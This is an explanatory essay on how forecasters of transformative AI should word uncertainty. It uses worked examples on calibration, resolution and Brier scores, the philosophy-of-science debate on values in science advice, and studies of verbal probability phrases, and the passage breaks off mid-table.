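# Hedging claims about transformative AI: how much uncertainty forecasters and researchers should express

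## What does it mean to hedge a forecast about advanced AI?

Researchers, forecasting groups and AI companies publish timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and governments, investors and private individuals plan around them. Much of this work is aimed at transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, though most forecasters pick a narrower milestone, such as a system that can do AI research without human help. The evidence about dates is thin, so anyone who offers a timeline has to decide how strongly to word a conclusion that may well be wrong. A hedge is any wording that weakens the claim, such as a probability, a range, a condition, a word like "could", or a general disclaimer.

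### One belief in four wordings

Suppose that a forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, gives a 40% chance that by the end of 2031 some AI system will be able to do any remote job as well as a skilled person. She thinks 2029 the likeliest single year. She could publish any of these sentences:

- "AI will be able to do any remote job in 2029."
- "There is a 40% chance that AI will be able to do any remote job by the end of 2031."
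- "AI could be able to do any remote job by 2031."
- "Nobody knows when AI will be able to do any remote job."

If a forecaster gives only her most likely year, 2029, readers will infer that she is nearly sure of it, which she isn't. Anyone can check the forecast in January 2030, and by her own estimate it will probably be wrong, because she gives even her most likely year less than a 50% chance.

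A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2031 leans slightly against its arrival by then. A reader can compare her estimate with another forecaster's 5% and weigh it against the cost of preparing. A single outcome cannot refute the estimate, but a reader who collects enough of her forecasts can check whether about 40% of the claims she rates this way come true.

A forecaster who says that an AI milestone "could" arrive by a given date may think the probability is 2% or 90%. Her forecast can't be shown wrong, whether or not the milestone arrives.

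"Nobody knows" is somewhat useful as a warning against forecasts that name an exact year, but it doesn't indicate whether 2031 deserves more attention than 2080. Because it is a claim about the state of knowledge, the arrival of the milestone would not count for or against it.

Forecasts hedged in different ways appeared in the autumn of 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, as writing that the intelligence explosion (a very fast rise in ability once AI systems do the work of improving AI) "will be happening in 2027 after all", hedged only with "it seems like". The same article quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows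 the government. His forecast has a deadline and fairly definite outcomes, but the reader must guess whether "reasonable" means 5% or 40%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites a tweet in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". It also cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who thought 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

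### Hedges that inform and hedges that do not

An informative hedge replaces a strong claim with a weaker but still definite one, for example by giving a probability, a range or stated conditions. An uninformative hedge weakens the claim without putting a definite one in its place. "All forecasts are uncertain" applies equally to every sentence in a document, so it doesn't help a reader decide which sentences to trust less. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the speaker could have used the same words while believing something quite different. This is nearly always true of "could", which is compatible with thinking an event unlikely and with thinking it likely.

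A single document can contain both sorts of hedge. In the title of its November 2026 post, the AI Futures Project writes that it "looks like" the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027. In the text, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will "likely" arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They explain this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human team without any AI. The forecast gives a milestone, a window and a condition, and "likely" presumably means a probability of more than half. If governments force a substantial slowdown and the year ends without such a system, the forecast has not failed, because its condition did not hold. The disclaimer at the top of the post is also informative,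 since the forecasters allow that their modelling may contain errors but think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

They also cite an estimate from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, that progress at Anthropic now runs at about twice its historical rate, and that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The range is more useful than "about twice" alone, but a percentage would make it more useful still, because people differ on whether "would not be surprised" describes a range with a 50% chance of containing the true figure or one that almost certainly contains it.

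Definite wording also gives critics something specific to dispute, whereas a claim like "AI could transform research soon" gives them little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of the same milestone in the same year at under 50%, "but not so far under". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the inputs, arguing that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that AI can manage in real research work.

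### Reading a forecast that leans late

Forecasts of AI milestones are usually lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive very late or never, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and then declines slowly. The invented forecast below has this shape and fills in the rest of the belief described above.

| Period of arrival | Probability in this period | Probability of arrival by its end |
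|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 12% | 22% |
| 2030 | 10% | 32% |
| 2031 | 8% | 40% |
| 2032 | 6% | 46% |
| 2033 | 4% | 50% |
| 2034–2040 | 20% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | |

The *mode* is the single most likely year, here 2029. The period 2034–2040 has a higher total probability, but that 20% is spread over seven years. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, here the end of 2033. The *80% interval* runs from the date by which the event is 10% likely to have happened to the date by which it is 90% likely, here from the end of 2028 to the end of 2060. All three describe the same forecast, but a reader who saw them reported separately would think they came from different forecasters.

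In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a real forecast of this kind, which Kokotajlo held before the November update. The forecast was for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects to summarising this as "4 years" because almost everyone would hear "between 3 and 5 years".

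*Overprecision* means giving ranges too narrow for the confidence attached to them. If the forecaster in the table said she was 80% sure of arrival between 2028 and 2032, she would be overprecise, because her own probabilities for those years add up to only 43%. Someone who rules out arrival before 2045 may be as overprecise as someone who insists on 2027. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasts of the previous 18 months expected slower progress than occurred. The worst underestimates came from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

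*Calibration* and *resolution* describe a whole record of forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them come true. Resolution is how well the probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. Suppose 40 of 100 claims come true. A forecaster who gives every claim 40% is perfectly calibrated. So is a colleague who gives 70% to 50 of the claims, of which 35 come true, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 come true. But only the colleague's forecasts help anyone tell the likely claims from the unlikely ones. Because a forecaster can achieve good calibration by hedging and still be of little use, methods of scoring forecasts also reward resolution.

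*Ex-ante calibration* means matching the strength of a conclusion to the evidence available when it is stated. Unlike the previous two terms, it gives a way to judge a single conclusion before the outcome is known. If the milestone arrives in 2028, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance by then may still have read her evidence correctly, and someone who flatly announced 2028 from the same evidence was right by luck.

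### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue over whether AI forecasters hedge too much are often answering different questions: how uncertain a forecaster should be, how much of that uncertainty she should express, and how people should protect their plans in case she is wrong.

How uncertain a forecaster should be depends only on the evidence, and the answer is something like the table. How much of that uncertainty she should express depends a good deal on the audience, and she may have decent reasons to state something different from what she believes. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* usually states probabilities close to the view they held before deferring to other people. They do this to avoid "deference cascades", in which forecasters copy one another and then mistake the copies for independent support. The commenter's view after deferring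 is a bit wider and has a later median.

Hedging can also mean insuring one's plans, as it does for investors, which is separate from how a forecast is worded. Ord uses the word this way when he recommends that governments hedge against transformative AI coming soon by putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than the raw probabilities would warrant. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and averts a $100 million loss if the milestone arrives by the end of 2029. At the table's 22% probability, the safeguard is worth $22 million in expectation, so the forecaster should buy it even though she thinks it 78% likely that she will not need it. Plans can also be insured against late arrival. Mowshowitz rejects both plans that presume more time than 2027 allows and plans that collapse if 2027 passes uneventfully.

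Confusing these questions leads people to misunderstand each other. A listener can take "prepare for 2029" as a prediction that transformative AI will arrive in 2029, or take "it probably won't come by 2029" as advice not to prepare. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from this confusion. People worried about catastrophe talk about the near years because arrival then would matter most, while more conservative people talk about later years because arrival then is more likely. Both are right under the probabilities in the table, which gives a 22% chance of arrival within three years and a 54% chance of arrival after 2032.

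### Why AI milestones make it harder

Weather forecasters hedge too, but AI milestones, unlike rain, have no agreed definition, happen rarely, and can be affected by the forecasts themselves.

Forecasts about advanced AI use different definitions, and readers learn almost nothing from a carefully stated range of dates if they don't know which definition it refers to. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. In one survey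 of AI researchers cited in the report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Forecasting something easy to measure does not fully solve this problem. Forecasting platforms need criteria that someone can verify, and Sarma and colleagues think this narrows what is being forecast and probably makes the predicted dates earlier. In a reply to a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Broad Timelines*, Ord says a "measurable and uncontroversial" definition need not be the best thing to forecast, since it may miss the features people care about.

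Calibration needs many settled cases, but the arrival of AGI would also happen only once, and it has not happened yet. A forecaster can build a record on short questions, such as whether a model will pass a given test by December, but Sarma and colleagues point out that good calibration on those does not guarantee it on long, fuzzy ones. Harford recalls that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied expert prediction, proposed tying the forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is about the death of all humans. Tetlock is now involved in a project that also asks for the chance of smaller AI disasters, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives lost, because people can observe those and perhaps learn something about the larger ones.

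Another problem is that a forecast may change what it describes. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, began as an observation and became a target that the industry worked to meet. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* explains that warnings can have the opposite effect, because a frightening forecast can prompt precautions that make it wrong.

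Suppose the risk of some disaster is 60% if nobody warns of it, and every 10 points of announced risk prompt precautions that cut the real risk by 5 points. If forecasters announce 60%, the real risk falls to 30%, and if they announce 30%, it falls to 45%. If they announce 40%, the real risk falls to 40%, so the forecast is accurate. A reader who replied to the essay pointed out that such a self-consistent number always exists if the real risk responds smoothly to the announced one. It may not exist if the response is abrupt. For example, if governments do nothing when the announced risk is below 50%, but otherwise take drastic measures that cut the real risk to 10%, no announcement is accurate.

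Stating the conditions avoids this problem. A forecast of "60% if governments do nothing, 10% if they take drastic measures" stays accurate whatever governments do. The essay adds that unstated conditions probably explain part of the gap between experts' estimates of AI risk, because some assume a strong response and others assume none. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes a conditional forecast from a causal one. A forecaster might sensibly give a higher chance of disaster if companies slow down than if they don't, because companies slow down when they have seen something alarming. That forecast would not imply that slowing down causes disasters.

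### The two worries

The worry about overconfidence is that strong wording leads people to act on knowledge that nobody has. The critic titotal objected to forecasts like AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario, arguing that people make serious life decisions based on a weak model. *The practical value of flawed models* replies that titotal is suitably unsure about the dates but far too sure of this conclusion. If a named year passes without incident, the public may also dismiss the people who named it, along with a real danger that would arrive later.

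A forecaster can hedge so much that her forecasts are no use to anyone. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, describes a "reflexive hedge", the insistence that we just don't know, as a way to avoid being wrong without committing to a view. He notes that nobody would tell the public to relax about an asteroid with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth. Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because according to Ord the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until the events are already happening, when only crude responses remain.

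A hedged forecast can mislead readers into expecting a definite outcome and still be impossible to prove wrong. Many readers would take "AI could replace every remote worker by 2029" as a prediction that this will happen by 2029, but because the author wrote "could", the claim isn't wrong if it doesn't.

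## What does a forecast lose when it is hedged too much?

A forecaster with good evidence about a risk can word her forecast so cautiously that nobody benefits from the evidence. Her readers' loss depends on what they would have done with a plainer forecast, so it is easiest to calculate when one of them has to decide whether to spend money.

Suppose a government office receives 100 warnings a year about harm from AI, for example that criminals will use a new model to shut down a hospital network. The risk is really 30% in 50 of these cases and 2% in the other 50. Preparing for a case costs $10 million and prevents the harm, while being caught unprepared costs $100 million. If the office doesn't prepare, its expected loss is $100 million times the probability of harm, so it should prepare whenever that probability is above 10%.

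### Four ways to report the same risks

If a forecaster can tell the two groups apart and says "30%" for one and "2%" for the other, the office prepares for the 50 high-risk cases at a cost of 500. It leaves the other 50 alone, and on average one of them goes wrong and costs 100, which brings the total to 600.

Another forecaster says "16%" every time. She is perfectly calibrated, because on average 16 of the 100 cases end in harm, 15 of them high-risk and one low-risk. But 16% is above the office's threshold, so the office prepares for every case and spends 1,000. It spends half of that on the low-risk cases, where it averts an expected loss of only 100.

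A more timid forecaster can tell the groups apart but dislikes sounding sure, so she moves every probability halfway to 50%. Her 30% becomes 40% and her 2% becomes 26%. Both figures are above the threshold, so the office again prepares for everything and spends 1,000.

The last forecaster says it is too early to tell. If the office treats a risk without a number as no risk, it does not prepare, and the 16 expected harms cost it 1,600.

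### Splitting the Brier score

The *Brier score* is a standard measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts, and it doesn't account for the consequences of errors. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A 30% forecast of a harm scores 0.49 if the harm happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21 if the risk really is 30%.

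Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Uncertainty* depends only on the events. It is the overall frequency of harm multiplied by the frequency of no harm, here 0.16 × 0.84, or 0.134. *Reliability*, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so a low figure is good. It is calculated by grouping cases that received the same probability, squaring the gap between each group's probability and its frequency of harm, and averaging over all cases. *Resolution* is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. The two groups in the example have frequencies of 30% and 2%, each 14 percentage points from 16%, so a forecaster who separates them has a resolution of 0.14 squared, or about 0.020.

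| What the forecaster says | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or 2% | 0 | 0.020 | 0.115 | 600 |
| 16% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.134 | 1,000 |
| 40% or 26% | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.149 | 1,000 |
| "Too early to say", read as 0% | 0.026 | 0 | 0.160 | 1,600 |

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, remarks that reliable forecasts, such as a constant forecast of 16%, are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative.

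The timid forecaster has a worse Brier score than the one who always says 16%, but she has lost less information. Her resolution is intact because she still gives the two groups different numbers. An office that knew her habit could double each number's distance from 50% to recover 30% and 2%, which would bring its costs back down to 600. It couldn't recover the difference between the groups from forecasts that are all 16%. Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking weather forecasts, say more generally that statisticians can correct poor reliability afterwards but not poor resolution.

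Weather offices can correct for a forecaster's habitual hedging because they have large archives of past forecasts and outcomes. Readers of AI forecasts have few settled cases from which to learn how much a forecaster shades her numbers, and they can easily correct the wrong person. A correction that turns a hedged 30% back into 10% would also give 10% for a forecaster who really believed 30%.

The Brier scores are also a poor guide to the size of the losses. Going from 40% or 26% to 0% worsens the score by only about 0.011 but adds another 600 to the office's losses. The score penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but the office loses far more from an unexpected harm than from a wasted precaution.

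Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration, which rules out the constant 16%. A sharp forecast is a concentrated one, meaning a narrow range for a date or a probability close to 0% or 100% for a yes-or-no event. Calibration comes first, so a forecaster gets no credit for a narrow range that keeps missing. Between two well-calibrated forecasters, the sharper one is better. For yes-or-no events, this is much the same as preferring resolution, since a forecaster can be both sharp and calibrated only by being good at telling likely cases from unlikely ones.

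The principle is harder to apply to a one-off event such as the arrival of transformative AI, because nobody can check calibration on a single event. Sharpness alone is no reason to prefer a forecaster who names 2029 to one who gives a range from next year to never.

### Too much alarm or too little

The timid forecaster and the one who said it was too early to tell would probably both call themselves cautious, but their hedges have opposite effects on the office. Moving a forecast towards 50% makes a small risk look bigger. If a 2% risk is reported as 26%, it looks thirteen times as large, and the office wastes money on it. Saying that it is too early to tell makes every risk look smaller, at least to a reader who acts only on established dangers.

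The harm from either hedge depends on the threshold for action. In the next table, the loss stays at 100 and only the cost of preparing for a case changes.

| Cost of preparing | Prepare above | 30% or 2% | 16% every time | 40% or 26% | "Too early to say", read as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 10% | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 20% | 1,100 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
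| 35 | 35% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,850 | 1,600 |

When preparing costs 1, the office should prepare for every case, and it will do so on any forecast that admits some risk. The timid forecaster, who shades her numbers towards the middle, therefore does no harm, but the one who refuses to give a number leaves the office with costs sixteen times higher than necessary. When preparing costs 35, even a 30% risk isn't worth the expense. Refusing to give a number now does no harm, while the timid forecaster leads the office to waste money on 50 cases. At a cost of 20, her forecasts are worse than none, because the office spends 2,000 to avoid an expected loss of 1,600. The constant 16% forecast also errs in both directions, leading to too much preparation when the threshold is 10% and too little when it is 20%.

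This matters for forecasts about advanced AI because one published forecast reaches people who require very different levels of risk before they act. A company deciding whether to log what its AI agents do can act on a small risk, since logging is cheap. A government deciding whether to halt the training of new models would need a much larger risk to justify doing so. The same hedge may therefore be harmless to the company but badly mislead the government. The separated forecasts are at least as good as the alternatives in every row of the table, and the forecaster didn't need to know what preparing would cost.

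The example is limited in two ways. First, all its risks are below 50%, so moving them towards the middle always exaggerates them. The same habit would turn a 90% likelihood into 70% and encourage too little preparation. Second, "too early to say" doesn't literally mean 0%. An office that prepared for every danger it couldn't rule out would spend 1,000 in response, so the figure of 1,600 depends on an assumption about how officials behave, which only evidence about real governments can settle.

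### Why forecasters hedge anyway

The Brier score by itself gives forecasters no reason to hedge. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², where lower is better. She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when she reports p.

Blame can give a forecaster different interests from her office's, because people rarely blame her equally for missing a harm and for raising a false alarm. Suppose she can only warn or stay silent, and a missed harm brings her 100 times as much blame as a false alarm. She should then warn whenever the risk is above about 1%, so she warns in all 100 cases and the office spends 1,000. Now suppose her colleagues mock failed predictions of doom and forgive silence, so that a false alarm brings five times as much blame as a missed harm. She should then stay silent unless the risk is above 83%,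 so she never warns and the office loses 1,600. Her interests would match the office's only in the unlikely case that a missed harm brought exactly nine times as much blame as a false alarm.

A forecaster who is allowed vaguer words can say that the harm "could" happen and escape much of the blame whether or not it does. This makes the reflexive hedge that Zucker complained about attractive, and she risks very little by using it because other people bear the losses.

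Contests can also reward hedging, though in narrower circumstances. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, analysed contests in which the forecaster with the best total score on the quadratic rule (the Brier score reversed so that higher is better) takes the whole prize. The paper gives a counterexample to the common assumption that honesty is the best strategy in such a contest if there are enough questions. Every event in it has a true probability of, say, either 10% or 90%, picked at random. One forecaster knows which, and her rivals don't, so they believe 50%. If everyone reports roughly what they believe, the informed forecaster can improve her chance of winning by moving each report halfway to 50%, as the timid forecaster did. With 32 events or any larger number, reporting 70% where she believes 90%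 beats any strategy that stays, on average, within about 4 points of her beliefs.

A rival who says 50% takes a penalty of 0.25 on every event. If the informed forecaster says 90%, her penalty is 0.01 when she is right and 0.81 when she is wrong, so she stays ahead only if she is right on more than 70% of events. If she says 70%, her penalties are 0.09 and 0.49, and she needs to be right on only 60%. If she is in fact right on 90% of events, hedging raises her average penalty from 0.09 to 0.13, but she is more likely to stay ahead. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that slows the game down when it is ahead.

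In that case the gain is tiny, because someone whose true probabilities are 90% would almost certainly win anyway. The gain is larger when her advantage is modest. If her true probabilities were 70% and her rivals all said exactly 50%, then over 32 events she would win about 87% of the time by honestly saying 70% and about 97% of the time by saying 60%.

Forecasting contests can encourage exaggeration as well as hedging. Monroe and colleagues prove that when one forecaster is far ahead and everyone reports honestly, someone can gain by deviating, but they don't know what strategies the contestants would settle on when there are more than two events. In a contest with one event between an informed and an uninformed forecaster, they find that the uninformed one should say 0% or 100% at random, and even the informed one should exaggerate. Two rivals of similar ability will report almost honestly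 if each is unsure enough about the other's answers and thinks that either of them might well win. With several strong contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect this to favour exaggeration, as past winners have reported. The result therefore explains hedging by a forecaster who is far ahead, but AI forecasting has few of those, and a forecaster trying to stand out among many equals has more reason to be bold.

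### Can scientists hedge their way out of value judgements?

The discussion so far has assumed that the forecaster supplies the probability and the office sets the threshold. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether these two jobs can be separated. If they can't, a scientist who words a conclusion cautiously has chosen, on the public's behalf, which mistakes matter more.

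Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that ethical judgements are part of scientific reasoning itself, as well as of the choice of what to study. No amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, he said, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that their first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and how they had chosen that threshold.

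The office's threshold is an example of what Rudner meant. It is 10% only because preparing costs 10 and a harm costs 100. But the forecaster gave a probability of 30% and left the decision to the office, so she never had to accept the hypothesis that a harm would happen.

Rudner anticipated this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, so she has still made the same kind of judgement, now about the probability. He is partly right, since she did have to decide when to stop checking her number. But this judgement is much less troubling than the original one if her likely error is small. If she reports an 11% risk as 9%, the office won't prepare, and its expected loss will be 11 instead of the 10 it would have spent on preparing. A small error in a probability changes the decision only near the threshold,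 where both options cost nearly the same. Rudner's reply is stronger when the error may be large. If the office ignores what it takes to be a 2% risk and the risk is really 30%, its expected loss is 30 instead of 10. Forecasts of transformative AI are much closer to this second case, because able people with the same evidence give very different probabilities.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, proposed a way to stop the regress. He agreed that scientists who must say whether a chemical causes cancer have to make the judgement Rudner described, but he denied that they must give a yes-or-no answer. They can report a range, show how the answer changes between models, say that an outcome is possible, or make the conclusion conditional on an assumption. The philosopher Heather Douglas had objected that a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and that deciding whether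 this matters is a moral judgement. Betz answered that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the fact that coal burns, or in the extreme case admit that they don't know.

His model was the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists hardly understand a process and should say so. As their knowledge improves, they may be able to give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, and finally a full probability distribution with its assumptions.

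Betz was therefore recommending only as much vagueness as the evidence requires. If the forecaster in the example could firmly establish the 30% and the 2%, the guidance would have her state them. Ranges would often be just as useful to the office. If she could vouch only for "20% to 45%" and "1% to 5%", the office would still know which cases to prepare for, because neither range includes its 10% threshold, and would still expect to spend 600.

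His proposal works poorly when the only secure claim is very weak. "Harm is possible" is true in all 100 cases, so it has no more resolution than a constant 16%. The office must either prepare for everything, at a cost of 1,000, or for nothing, at a cost of 1,600. Betz points out that possibilities are relevant to policy, for instance when officials plan for the worst case, and he is right if the office can afford to take the precaution everywhere. But an office with a limited budget needs to know which of the 100 possibilities to worry about, and a rough, fallible ranking would help it more than a certainty that applies equally to all of them.

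Betz acknowledged the related complaint that policymakers may ignore advice if it is too nuanced. He said its proponents hadn't provided detailed evidence, but he took it seriously and called for more research. He also claimed only that scientists *can* hedge enough to avoid value judgements. Whether they *should* depends on how much one cares about keeping those judgements out of science. One reason to care, according to *Values Bias and Replicability*, is that scientists with different values make different methodological choices, which contributes to inconsistent results. The paper recommends hedging as one remedy.

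### What an adviser still has to choose

Even if Betz is right that some sufficiently hedged statement is always free of value judgements, an adviser still has to decide whether to make that statement or a more useful one. Steele (2012) had already focused on this kind of choice in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*. She agreed with critics that Rudner's reasoning was flawed, but thought his conclusion holds for science advisers for the practical reason that they have to communicate their results in some particular form.

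Suppose the office's form has two boxes, "below 10%" and "10% or more". In one case, most of the forecaster's evidence suggests about 8%, but a model she half trusts gives 25%. Neither box lets her report both. If she ticks the lower one, the office may be unprepared, and if she ticks the higher one, it may waste money, so a conscientious forecaster will consider which error would be worse. A form with more boxes would still force some choices like this, and researchers have measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are rounded to a few steps.

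Betz could reply that the form is at fault and that the forecaster should write a paragraph instead, which is often good advice. But an official then has to extract a decision from the paragraph, and if the official does this badly, the forecaster could have foreseen it. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or resources to identify and state every uncertainty, and he treats freedom from value judgements as an ideal to approach. Steele and Betz disagree less than their titles suggest, because he is discussing what a scientist could say to an ideally patient reader and she is discussing what advisers can say to the readers they have.

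In a reply to Betz, the philosopher Stephen John denied that the IPCC is an example of the ideal in practice. He argued, among other things, that a hedged finding is always relative to some body of evidence, and that hedging the finding does not settle what should count as evidence. This seems to me the hardest objection for AI forecasters to answer.

Forecasters who rely only on peer-reviewed studies work from results on older models, so they tend to notice rapid progress late. Those who also use companies' claims about their own systems notice it sooner but sometimes fall for marketing. Both groups can give careful ranges, but the ranges will differ because the groups chose different evidence. Readers can't see that choice from the ranges alone. Forecasters can't avoid making it, but it helps if they disclose which evidence they used.

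John also objected to Betz's standard of proof. He argued that if only hedged claims could be beyond reasonable doubt, it would be hard to understand how a jury could ever reasonably find a defendant guilty. The comparison is partly sound, since juries do reach unhedged conclusions on fallible evidence. But the law sets a jury's standard of proof in advance, taking into account the harm of convicting an innocent person. Nobody has set such a standard for announcing that transformative AI is near, so a forecaster who states it plainly has to choose her own.

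Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, compare three rules that an adviser might follow. Under the first, which they associate with Betz, she says only what she is highly confident of. Under the second, which they associate with Steele, she says whatever she expects to lead to the best policy. Under the third, which they prefer to explore, she says whatever she expects to make the policymaker's probabilities most accurate. They mention squared distance from the truth, as in the Brier score, as one measure of accuracy. In practice, an adviser following the third rule tries to bring the policymaker's probability as close as possible to her own.

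They consider it procedurally unjust to choose words for their effect on policy, because this lets unelected scientists skew decisions towards their own moral views. They also object to the demand for high confidence because it rules out useful simplifications. A forecaster may know that a rough statement, though false in its details, would give an official a more accurate picture than a precise one the official can't follow.

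They acknowledge that their own rule seems to require lying whenever a lie would make the official's beliefs more accurate. If he halves every probability he hears, a forecaster who believes 30% should apparently tell him 60%. Once he discovers this, he will discount her forecasts more heavily, and anyone who checks her published numbers will find them badly calibrated. But the rule does explain what is wrong with some hedges that contain no false statement. If the forecaster believes the risk is 30% and knows that the official takes "too early to say" to mean 0%, she can predict that those words will leave him 30 points below her view.

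## Should uncertainty about AI be stated in words, in numbers, or without a probability at all?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior planner at the State Department asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the warning, what odds the board had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls answering that his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, whose answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

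The board members had gone over the text together and thought they agreed. No attack came in 1951, but that couldn't settle who was right, because both a 20% forecast and an 80% forecast allow for that outcome. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) explains that the usual remedy is to score many judgments at once. Nobody can score "serious possibility" this way, because it's unclear whether it belongs with the 20% forecasts or the 80% ones.

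Kent wanted analysts to use five phrases with fixed meanings: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%. He reserved "possible" for important events whose odds couldn't be estimated from the evidence, and he forbade writers to modify it with "serious" or "distinct". Readers could then take "possible" to mean that the analyst had tried to estimate the odds and couldn't. Kent warned that readers would stop noticing the word if analysts also applied it to trivial things. AI companies use similar wording when they say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability in a new model.

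Kent's chart was poorly suited to small risks of terrible events. It had no phrase for a 15% chance, which falls between "almost certainly not" and "probably not". Kent also admitted that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would sound more dismissive than the writer intended.

Analysts largely agreed on what some of his words meant, even without a chart. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, found that 90% of the analysts placed "probably" within 10 percentage points of 75%. Only 49% placed "serious possibility" within 10 points of the most common answer.

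Kent's colleagues never adopted his chart as a standard glossary. American intelligence agencies now have official lists of probability words, but the Defense Intelligence Agency said in a 2015 memorandum that it did not "condone" percentages (quoted in Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, 2017).

### What readers make of "very likely"

The IPCC has tried something like Kent's plan on a larger scale. It gives its authors seven likelihood phrases and prints a table of their meanings in its reports. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the IPCC's authors had meant.

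One group got no help, and another could click to open the IPCC's table. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence. The next table gives the median answers.

| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Reading without figures in the sentence | Reading with figures in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
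| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

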